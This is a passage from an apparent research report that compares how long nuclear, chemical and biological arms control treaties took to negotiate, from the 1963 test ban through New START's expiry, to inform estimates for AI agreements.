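The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* puts the negotiations at more than eight years, which means they began well before the Geneva talks. The test ban took longer than the average for either of Guest's classes of nuclear arms agreements (3.4 and 3.9 years) when measured from the start of formal talks, but less than a fifth of his four-year figure when measured from the political trigger.

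The nine-month figure is a poor guide to a negotiation that starts from nothing. When the crisis came, the governments had already spent four years learning which provisions the other side would never accept, and the West had a draft ready. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that delegations should keep meeting even without any prospect of progress, so that they can move fast if the political mood changes. His example, the test ban, supports this argument, although the breakthrough came from letters between leaders and a special mission to Moscow, while the committee in Geneva stayed deadlocked. The earlier work mattered mainly because it left the envoys little to write.

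Having only three parties, compared with eighteen on the Geneva committee, also sped up the talks. London had instructed Hailsham to follow the American lead, so in practice they were nearly bilateral. But this speed meant leaving out other allies. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly that Washington had not consulted him. President de Gaulle refused to sign for France even though Kennedy had hinted at help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary.

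But most of the time saved came from leaving out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. When the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had also seen an advantage in being able to keep testing underground without worrying that the Soviets were secretly doing the same.

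### What the limited treaty left undone

The treaty did a lot for public health, because it ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed first, but it did much less to restrain the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on four conditions, including an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, and such tests became routine. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' competition but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. China and France did not join. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980, and France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

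The ban on all tests, which the three governments had set out to negotiate in 1958, took far longer. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, states party to the limited treaty tried to extend it to underground tests at a conference in January 1991, but the United States made clear that it would block any amendment. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed a separate comprehensive treaty in 1996, which is still not in force. Burr and Montford noted in 2003 that the United States and China had not ratified it. Baker (2023) judged in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that it was not on track to enter into force.

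For the original goal, the time from formal talks to signature was about 38 years. The 1963 treaty may have contributed to the delay. Fallout had made testing a public issue, and once most of it stopped, governments had less reason to fear voters' anger over underground tests. This is a guess about motives, but any agreement that deals first with the most visible part of a danger risks reducing the pressure to deal with the rest.

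### How much of this was fear

The United States had offered a limited ban three times before the crisis, so fear of another Cuba can't explain the offer. That fear might explain why Kennedy persisted after the talks failed in January 1963, but he also had a strong motive to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. At a press conference in March, he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he called this the "greatest possible danger". China worried him most. His advisers hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, though some doubted that a ban that allowed underground tests would stop a determined country.

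Khrushchev matters more, since he was the one who changed his mind about a limited ban. There is decent evidence that the crisis affected him. He offered inspections within two months of it, and at the end of the year he and Brezhnev called for energetic efforts to solve problems that might cause new crises, in *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962). Sokov suggests that after a bad scare, adversaries look for something constructive to do together so that they can stabilise the relationship quickly, and the unfinished test ban was available.

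The timing fits this explanation poorly. Fear should have been strongest in the winter, yet the winter talks failed over a handful of inspections, and Khrushchev rejected a limited ban out of hand until late spring. By July, when he accepted one, he had hardened his position on inspections, the term he most disliked. If fear influenced him, it led him only to an agreement that required little of him.

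Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the dates better. Soviet and Chinese leaders held hostile talks in July 1963, around the time of the test-ban talks. In June the British ambassador in Washington had said that the chances of a test ban depended on how the talks with China went. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on such an emotional subject. Much of this evidence is Western officials' guesses about Soviet motives, and Khrushchev brushed off Harriman's hints about the Chinese bomb. But in October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed with Kennedy that the treaty would make China's political position more difficult, and Gromyko's wife had told the American ambassador much the same in July.

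Soviet leaders also feared the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to West Germany. By 1963 both that fear and public alarm over fallout were years old, so neither can explain why the treaty came that summer. But the alarm over fallout helps explain the treaty's form. Khrushchev told the envoys that a ban in three environments would meet the demands of world opinion. The United States and the Soviet Union had also just tested heavily, which may have made it easier to stop.

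The crisis probably brought the test ban treaty forward, because it made both leaders want a visible agreement and led them to write to each other about it. The documents don't show whether Khrushchev would have accepted the Western draft in 1963 anyway because of China, so it is unclear how much sooner the treaty came. The hotline is better evidence that fear can speed up an agreement. It dealt directly with the danger the two leaders had just been through, and neither China nor fallout gave them a reason to sign it. It also required no inspectors or limits on weapons.

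## Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow

From 1969 Washington and Moscow negotiated a series of agreements that limited the size of their nuclear arsenals, which the 1963 test ban had not done. The limits applied mainly to missiles, their launchers and bombers. Satellites can see those, but warheads go into storage once they come off a missile, and Gottemoeller notes that neither country has so far been willing to let foreign inspectors into sensitive warhead facilities. Because the same two governments negotiated on the same subject for four decades, comparing their treaties shows fairly clearly why some talks took longer than others.

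SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces. For the last three treaties in the table, the time is counted from a meeting between the two presidents, because the delegations began work in stages.

| Treaty | Clock starts | Signature | Time | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | Satellites |
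| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6 years 7 months | Satellites |
| INF | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years | Inspections and satellites |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | Inspections and satellites |
| START II | June 1992 | January 1993 | 6½ months | Mostly START I's rules |
| Moscow Treaty | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | None of its own |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | 1 year | Inspections and satellites |

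The six agreements other than INF, which covered shorter-range missiles, took 3.4 years on average, the same as Guest's mean for strategic arms agreements. Even the closest to that average, SALT I, took ten months less. SALT I, SALT II and START I averaged about six years, while the three later treaties averaged about eight months. Guest's mean combines two very different kinds of negotiation, so it is a poor guide for a forecaster who knows which kind is coming.

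### SALT I and the delay over Czechoslovakia

President Johnson first proposed limiting both missiles and defences against them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. If two countries cap their missiles while one keeps improving its defences, the other will eventually doubt that its missiles could get through, and will want more of them. According to Gottemoeller, the Soviet leaders were baffled by the idea that limiting defences could be a good thing. She thinks they had never heard the argument in detail, because their military kept nuclear doctrine to itself.

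A year later Moscow was ready to talk. The two governments planned to announce a summit on 21 August 1968, but Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia the night before to crush its reform movement, and Johnson called off the announcement. President Nixon took office in January 1969 and spent months reviewing the American position. Formal talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November, almost 15 months after the invasion. The table excludes the time between Glassboro and Helsinki, which was nearly as long as the negotiations themselves.

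The talks soon stalled over whether to limit only defences, as Moscow preferred, or offensive missiles too. In May 1971 the leaders announced a compromise that Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador had worked out privately. The delegations would write a full treaty on defences, but only an interim agreement freezing the number of offensive launchers. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both a year later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 launchers each.

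SALT I included little or no verification beyond what each side could see for itself (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, 2025), and it limited launchers but not warheads. These omissions partly explain why it was quick to negotiate. Both countries were then learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so a country could respect the freeze and still multiply the number of targets it could hit.

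The SALT II negotiators inherited that problem and needed more than six and a half years to reach an agreement. Critics in Washington said the treaty still left the Soviet Union with large missiles that had room for many more warheads than American ones could carry. President Carter was already struggling to win the Senate's consent when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and SALT II never entered into force. A previous agreement doesn't guarantee that the next one will come quickly. SALT I had given the SALT II delegations few definitions and no inspection rules to copy.

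### Six years to ban one class of missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute behind it began in 1976, when, according to Gottemoeller, the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a new missile that could hit Western European capitals with little warning. European governments worried that the United States would not risk its own cities to answer such an attack. In December 1979 NATO made what it called a dual-track decision to deploy new American missiles in Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons.

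Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this type, including those already in place. Moscow wanted to stop the deployment, keep some of its own missiles, and count British and French ones against the Western total. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the mountains near Geneva. Both governments rejected it.

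The West German parliament voted on 22 November 1983 to accept the American missiles, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the intermediate-range missile talks the next day. The parallel START talks stopped in December. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to new talks that would cover intermediate-range missiles, strategic missiles and space weapons together. These opened on 12 March 1985, more than 15 months after the walkout.

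Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader only the day before, so it was his predecessor's government that had decided to return to Geneva. It had probably seen that the boycott was not stopping the deployments, and it wanted to restrain Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile-defence plan he had announced in 1983.

Gorbachev changed the Soviet position. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he and Reagan declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Fella and colleagues trace the origins of the INF Treaty to that meeting. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the leaders agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere, and Gorbachev accepted inspections in principle. But he insisted on a single package that would also confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended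 without an agreement.

A dispute over the US Strategic Defense Initiative was now holding up an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev separated the two issues in February 1987, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban that also covered missiles with somewhat shorter ranges. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, 14 months after the Reykjavik summit.

Much of the work in those months concerned inspections, which Moscow had resisted for decades. The United States had proposed intrusive ones, including short-notice visits to places where it suspected hidden missiles. Once the Soviets showed that they might accept, American officials had to consider that Soviet inspectors could make the same demands at sensitive sites in the United States. In August 1987 Washington proposed less intrusive inspections. The worldwide ban made this easier to justify, because inspectors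 no longer had to count the missiles a country had kept. Any missile they found after the deadline for destruction would be a violation.

The final rules provided for data exchanges, inspections of listed sites and a permanent team of inspectors outside one missile plant in each country. Gottemoeller calls this a long-sought breakthrough. The talks also suggest that a government's demand for inspection is a poor guide to how much it will tolerate, since the Americans discovered their own limits only when Moscow stopped refusing their demands.

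Gottemoeller credits the treaty partly to the American deployments. She argues that once the new missiles were in Europe, Soviet leaders realised that they too could lose their command centres without warning. Albertson (2025), in *Life After New START*, is wary of the simple account that the United States built up its forces and the Soviets came back to bargain. He points out that American officials had little agreement about what to do between 1980 and 1985, and that the outcome depended on a reforming Soviet leader who wanted a deal.

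Both accounts seem partly right. The deployments began under Yuri Andropov and continued under Konstantin Chernenko. In the 16 months between the first deployments and Gorbachev taking office, the Soviet Union left the talks and then agreed to return, without conceding much. The large concessions came under Gorbachev. The missiles may have given any Soviet leader a reason to want the treaty, but only he was willing to concede enough to get it.

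### Whether Able Archer frightened Reagan into negotiating

In early November 1983, two weeks before the walkout, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations were already terrible. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. During the exercise the Soviet Union raised the alert level of some aircraft in Eastern Europe, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later reported that Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

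Some scholars think this scare changed American policy. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Reagan began to seek better relations in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, because of a series of nuclear frights in autumn 1983. Reagan's own writing gives her some support. On 18 November 1983 he noted in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. In January he gave a conspicuously friendly speech about the interests ordinary Americans and Russians shared. He later wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States.

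Others doubt that the scare was as serious as Gordievsky suggested. American intelligence analysts concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent, but a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought the estimate had been too complacent. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in Eastern European archives, has since argued that there was no real war scare around the exercise.

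Reagan may also have had other reasons for changing his mind, or may have changed it less than Fischer suggests. He had sent Brezhnev a conciliatory handwritten letter in April 1981. In October 1983, a month before Able Archer, he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. Jack Matlock, his adviser on Soviet affairs, said the shift towards negotiation had begun before the exercise.

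Reagan was probably more worried about nuclear war at the end of 1983 than at the beginning, though it is impossible to say how much of that came from Able Archer. The exercise seems to have had little effect on the treaty. The American delegation had never left the negotiations, and the Soviet delegation walked out 12 days after the exercise ended, so if Soviet leaders had been frightened, their fear did not keep them talking. Reagan's basic demand on these missiles hardly changed between 1981 and 1987, and the treaty gave him most of what he had first asked for. Alarm could lead Reagan to send friendlier signals, but an agreement still depended on Soviet concessions.

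With Able Archer as the trigger, the time to signature was four years and one month, almost exactly Guest's estimate for AI. The match is a coincidence, since the figure might have been much larger if Chernenko had lived another three years.

### Why START I took nine years

The START talks opened in June 1982 and lost the same 15 months as the INF talks. The Soviets then objected to SDI, refusing to cut their long-range missiles while the United States was free to build defences against the ones that remained. Johnson had made the same argument against Soviet defences to Kosygin in 1967. The Soviets kept linking missile cuts to limits on defences until September 1989. By then President Bush, who took office that January, had also spent several months reviewing American policy.

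These interruptions explain only part of the delay. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed on the main limits, 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. Their governments signed START I on 31 July 1991, so turning that outline into a treaty took more than half of the nine years.

The hardest part of the negotiations was deciding what counted as a warhead. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators used counting rules, which gave each type of missile a fixed number. Gottemoeller explains that they based this number on the most warheads that type had carried in tests. The Soviet SS-18, for instance, counted as ten warheads.

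Suppose a country has 50 missiles of a type that counts as ten warheads each, but has loaded only six on each one. It has 300 deployed warheads, but they count as 500 under the treaty. To meet a limit of 400, it must destroy ten missiles, since removing warheads wouldn't lower the count. This counting rule makes cheating harder, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than warheads. But it also means that every number in the rules affects how many weapons one side or the other must give up, so the delegations had to bargain over each number.

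Bombers were even harder to agree on, because the same aircraft can carry very different loads. The two sides had to settle by bargaining how many warheads each bomber would count as. Under the final rules, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. The two sides also had to write rules for missiles on trucks and trains, which satellites can easily lose track of. The last dispute, over how to tell a new type of missile from a modified old one, lasted until two weeks before the signing.

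The inspection rules would probably have taken even longer to negotiate without the INF Treaty. Baker observes that the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. By the time the START delegations were working out the details, officials on both sides had seen inspectors at work and knew they could tolerate inspections.

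START I took nine years to negotiate, which was nearly too long. Three weeks after the signing, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed. Four of the new countries, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, had strategic weapons on their territory. START I entered into force only in December 1994, after the four had agreed on how to take over the treaty's obligations.

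### Two short negotiations that relied on START I

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was the quickest of these agreements to negotiate and is the least detailed. In November 2001 President George W. Bush told President Putin that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Bush saw no need for a treaty, but Putin wanted the promise in writing. They signed a text of about 500 words on 24 May 2002. It included no definition of a warhead and no method for counting them, and its only deadline for the cuts was its own expiry date.

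The treaty also had no verification provisions of its own. Albertson notes that it depended on START I, under which the two countries could still inspect each other. A similarly brief treaty today would have no such agreement to rely on. Fella and colleagues call its reductions largely nominal, while Gottemoeller credits it with bringing deployed warheads down to about 2,200. The cuts were real, but Bush had announced the American ones before negotiations began, so the treaty mostly recorded a decision one side had already made. Six months is a fair estimate of how long it takes to write down what both presidents are already willing to do.

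New START is a better test because it had limits, definitions and inspections. Presidents Obama and Medvedev ordered the negotiation in April 2009. START I was due to expire on 5 December that year, but the presidents did not sign New START until 8 April 2010, four months after that deadline. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers and carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

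The delegations could take definitions and procedures from START I and negotiate only the changes. They also had experienced negotiators. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, had worked on START I in 1990 and 1991 as a self-described "lowly" State Department representative. After 15 years of START inspections, both governments knew which rules had worked and which had been a nuisance.

That experience let the two sides replace the most contentious part of the old treaty. New START dropped START I's fixed warhead numbers for missiles. Instead, each side declared how many warheads each missile actually carried, and inspectors checked the front ends of selected missiles to verify the declarations. This method requires more trust in inspectors than the START I rules did, which may be why the two sides didn't agree to it in 1991. New START kept a counting rule for bombers, with each bomber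 counted as one warhead.

The New START negotiators had other advantages besides an earlier treaty to work from. Albertson stresses that both governments wanted the treaty and left the hardest issues to other discussions, though he says it was still difficult to finish in the time available. The earlier text explains how they could negotiate a treaty with inspections in one year, when the first such treaty on strategic weapons had taken nine, but it doesn't explain why the presidents wanted an agreement.

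The negotiators also included an option to extend the treaty once, by five years. In 2021 Washington and Moscow used it within about two weeks of President Biden's inauguration, shortly before the treaty would have lapsed. They could act this quickly because negotiators had finished the text 11 years earlier.

### No successor to New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, leaving the treaty a "hollow shell" for its last three years, according to Albertson (2026) in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*. The two governments had set up a regular dialogue on strategic weapons in 2021, partly to prepare a replacement, but according to Fella and colleagues it had not met since January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

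Putin had offered to respect New START's main limits for another year to give negotiators time. President Trump declined, and on the day the treaty expired he called for experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two governments discussed the outlines of a future agreement.

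Washington and Moscow came closest to starting talks on a successor to New START on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls this language modest and non-committal, and short of the "denuclearisation" talks Trump had wanted. According to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis of the summit, the declaration set no timetable, ceilings or verification, and talks on a successor had not started.

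Russian officials lowered expectations further. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026). *Ушаков* (2026), from the regional news agency Bashinform, reported on 26 November that Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three countries had not yet scheduled separate consultations on nuclear risks. Formal talks have not begun, so their length cannot yet be measured.

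China is a large part of the difficulty. Trump wants it included, but it has only a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has long said the two should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. Portal Obronny adds a military reason, which is that China promises not to use nuclear weapons first and so needs enough of them to survive an attack. Because its arsenal is small, it relies on keeping their locations secret, and data exchanges and inspections would reveal some of those locations.

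Albertson thinks a treaty between the United States and Russia alone is achievable, and he would start by updating New START's text. But he thinks much of the practical knowledge of how to negotiate, ratify and verify such treaties has vanished. His proposal would add inspections of warhead storage sites, for which no earlier treaty has wording. A treaty with China would need rules that Beijing has never accepted with anyone. Either treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than New START, which took a year. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged talks soon, but warned that they would be complicated and long, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

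## Two worldwide treaties with inspections: nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons

Washington and Moscow could write inspection rules to suit themselves, but a worldwide treaty must also be acceptable to governments that have none of the weapons and still have to admit inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for all members and requires those that own them to destroy their stocks.

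States signed the NPT before anyone had written its inspection rules, but they settled almost all the inspection rules of the chemical treaty before signing it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections.

| Treaty | Clock starts | Date | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | First Irish proposal | October 1958 | 9 years 8 months |
| Non-proliferation | China's first nuclear test | October 1964 | 3 years 8 months |
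| Non-proliferation | Identical American and Soviet drafts | August 1967 | 10 months |
| Biological | Nixon renounces biological weapons | November 1969 | 2 years 4 months |
| Chemical | Work begins in Geneva | March 1980 | Nearly 12 years 10 months |
| Chemical | American draft treaty | April 1984 | Nearly 8 years 9 months |
| Chemical | Gas attack on Halabja, Iraq | March 1988 | Nearly 4 years 10 months |
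| Chemical | American concessions | May 1991 | 1 year 8 months |

Guest's figure of four years falls between the times taken by the two treaties with inspections, if the triggers were China's bomb and the attack on Halabja. The match is less impressive than it looks, because in both cases the main governments took years after the event to make the key concessions.

### China's bomb and the fleet that NATO never built

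The idea of a non-proliferation treaty came from Ireland, a small neutral country. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, submitted a draft resolution to the United Nations on 17 October 1958, according to the Irish Department of External Affairs' *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958). He needed the United States to win over its NATO allies, and the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes him waiting impatiently for Kennedy to replace Eisenhower in 1961. Ireland's resolution that year called for an agreement between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The General Assembly referred the matter to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired.

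China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, is the natural trigger for the treaty, but it did not make the U.S. government hurry. African leaders had already offered in July, before either superpower reacted publicly to the Chinese programme, to join an agreement against acquiring nuclear weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in a declassified history of its work under President Johnson that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were sceptical at first, and that non-proliferation only gradually became a more important goal. The agency had campaigned for the treaty and may exaggerate others' reluctance, but the dates support its account.

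The main obstacle was a NATO plan for a Multilateral Force, a nuclear missile fleet that several allies would own and crew together. American officials hoped it might one day become a European nuclear force. The Soviet Union saw it as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons, and at the end of 1964 Gromyko warned that Moscow would regard its creation as a hostile act. Each superpower presented a draft treaty in 1965, but they still disagreed about the fleet.

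By September 1966 the United States was ready to accept a treaty that ruled out the fleet, provided it did not have to renounce the plan openly. Gromyko said the text should include only the prohibitions, not what was allowed. On that basis negotiators tentatively agreed on the two central articles by December, about three months after Washington gave way on the fleet. Nuclear states would not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them, and non-nuclear states would not make or accept them.

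Leaving issues out of the text also let the two sides interpret it differently. In April 1967 the chief American negotiator, William Foster, gave his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a list of interpretations that the United States had worked out with its allies. One was that American weapons could stay in allied countries under American control. Roshchin replied only that unilateral interpretations would not bind his government.

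Foster needed the list because the United States had told its allies about the talks without consulting them on the wording. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly attacked him personally, and American officials spent months calming the West German government. The Americans had also kept West Germany out of the test-ban talks in 1963. Two governments can draft quickly by leaving their allies out, but if those allies must also sign, persuading them afterwards takes up some of the time saved.

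The Vietnam War disrupted the negotiations less than one might expect, probably because it did not involve nuclear weapons. The Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 apparently delayed them by nearly two months, while Moscow held off approving a partial draft. On 24 August the superpowers submitted separate but identical texts, both of which left the article on inspection blank.

### Agreeing to agree on inspection

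The blank article concerned safeguards, the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material. Compulsory safeguards had such strong support in the US Senate that a treaty without them might have failed there. The Soviets were willing to leave them out but refused to let Western Europe have a separate system.

West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to Euratom, a nuclear energy community with its own inspectors. Moscow objected that this amounted to allies inspecting one another. The Germans and others feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that France, which did not intend to sign, would gain a commercial advantage by escaping inspection.

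In March 1967 American officials drafted a compromise in which the IAEA would verify Euratom's own system. If the two organisations could not agree within three years on how to do that, the IAEA's ordinary safeguards would apply. The Euratom countries refused to accept that deadline. The Americans weakened it, and Roshchin then rejected the whole article.

To get round the problem, Roshchin proposed on 1 September that states could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. The two sides kept arguing over the article's first sentence until January 1968. Meanwhile, a German paper described the IAEA's future role as checking paperwork, while American officials expected it to do much more. The head of the State Department's planning council was ready to settle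 for merely urging states to accept safeguards if the Soviets had not agreed by mid-January.

The treaty they agreed on obliges each non-nuclear member to accept safeguards, on terms that it must negotiate with the IAEA in a separate agreement. The treaty settled which states had to admit inspectors and which organisation would send them, but left open what the inspectors could see, how often they could visit and who would pay.

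Italy and West Germany also did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently, and Italy proposed a limit of 15 or 20 years. The final text provides for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty. This fits Fearon's theory that states bargain harder over commitments they expect to last. Non-nuclear states wanted the nuclear powers to disarm in return, but got only a promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith".

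India wanted protection against China. Rusk told Gromyko that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India's signature, and India never joined. Washington had also dropped its earlier demand that China take part. The treaty was ready by 1968 partly because its sponsors went ahead without some of the countries that worried them most.

The General Assembly endorsed the non-proliferation treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 1 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Italy was not ready to sign in 1968. American intelligence reported unhappiness there over the "second-class status" of non-nuclear countries, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

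### Nine months for the model agreement

The IAEA's governing board set up a committee on the missing safeguards rules in April 1970, a month after the treaty entered into force. About 50 states took part, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016). The committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 and produced a model safeguards agreement.

Nine months is quick for an inspection text with so many participants. The NPT already required non-nuclear members to accept inspection, so the committee only had to decide how, and the IAEA had an existing system to build on. The committee also faced a deadline, because most of the countries that had ratified early had to conclude their agreements by the end of February 1972, as the IAEA reminded its members. In practice, the committee held developing countries' contributions to the cost of safeguards at their 1971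 level. It also helped that the Soviet Union had refused inspection on its own territory and the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept any, so the most powerful participants were writing rules mainly for others.

Individual countries then took much longer to bring their agreements into force, because each had to conclude one with the IAEA and complete its own legal procedures. The non-nuclear members of Euratom had to negotiate together over how IAEA and Euratom inspections would relate, which the 1968 text had left open. They signed in 1973, and their agreement entered into force in 1977. The treaty set a timetable but no automatic penalty for missing it. Countries without reactors had little reason to hurry because there was little to inspect, and any country with something to hide had a reason to stall. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered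 into force only in 1992.

Guest's mean of 9.4 years for safeguards agreements is weak evidence about bargaining in a crisis. After March 1971 the main terms were already written, and governments were negotiating with an agency that offered nearly all of them the same text. The agency was not a military rival and could not be frightened into a concession. The nine months the committee took are more relevant to how long it takes to write inspection rules, though only for governments that have already promised to accept them.

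The resulting system concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared, which was a serious weakness. Baker found that it repeatedly missed secret sites, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), named after the IAEA's number for the model agreement, reports that former inspectors publicly questioned the safeguards after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq later came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules.

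### Chemical weapons from Geneva to the Gulf War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Diplomats in Geneva discussed a complete ban from 1961. In the late 1970s an American-Soviet working group considered several features of the eventual treaty, including routine inspections and surprise visits to suspicious sites, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

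The Federation of American Scientists dates multilateral work on a chemical weapons treaty to 17 March 1980, but at first the Geneva working group had instructions only to define the issues. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by the chairman of the talks, dates the formal mandate to negotiate to 1983. Formal talks therefore lasted about ten years, nearly three years less than the table suggests.

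The superpowers disagreed about inspection from the start. In November 1983, 50 diplomats from 30 countries attended a workshop on verification at Tooele, Utah, but the Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania stayed away. In April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that provided for systematic inspection of chemical weapons sites. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, it still became the basis of the "rolling text", a working document that negotiators revised as they reached agreement. The Soviet Union later changed its mind about inspectors, which made the INF Treaty possible in 1987 and must have helped the chemical weapons talks too.

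On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed thousands of civilians. The attack apparently did not speed up negotiations, even though a treaty had seemed achievable since the mid-1980s and a draft already existed. The chairman of the negotiations wrote in June 1992 that a real sense of urgency had developed only since the previous year.

The change came after Iraq invaded Kuwait. As Bush, by then president, prepared for war in 1990, he warned that American and allied troops might face Iraqi gas, according to the National Defense University's *US Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. After the war, Bush (1991) said in *Statement on Chemical Weapons* that the conflict had "once again raised the specter of chemical weapons" and reinforced his belief in a worldwide ban.

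With that statement, on 13 May 1991, Bush made two large concessions and asked for a finished treaty within a year. He dropped the United States' demand to keep 2 percent of its stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and he gave up the right it had reserved to retaliate with gas. The chairman later credited the concessions of summer 1991 with making the basic obligations the same for everyone.

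Part of the explanation is probably that leaders respond to a threat to their own soldiers and not to an atrocity against another country's civilians. But Bush had been promoting a ban since 1984 and had brought new proposals to the United Nations in September 1989, before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Cold War was also ending, and Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. The Gulf War gave Bush a reason to abandon weapons that had already lost much of their value to him.

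### Surprise inspections and chemical factories

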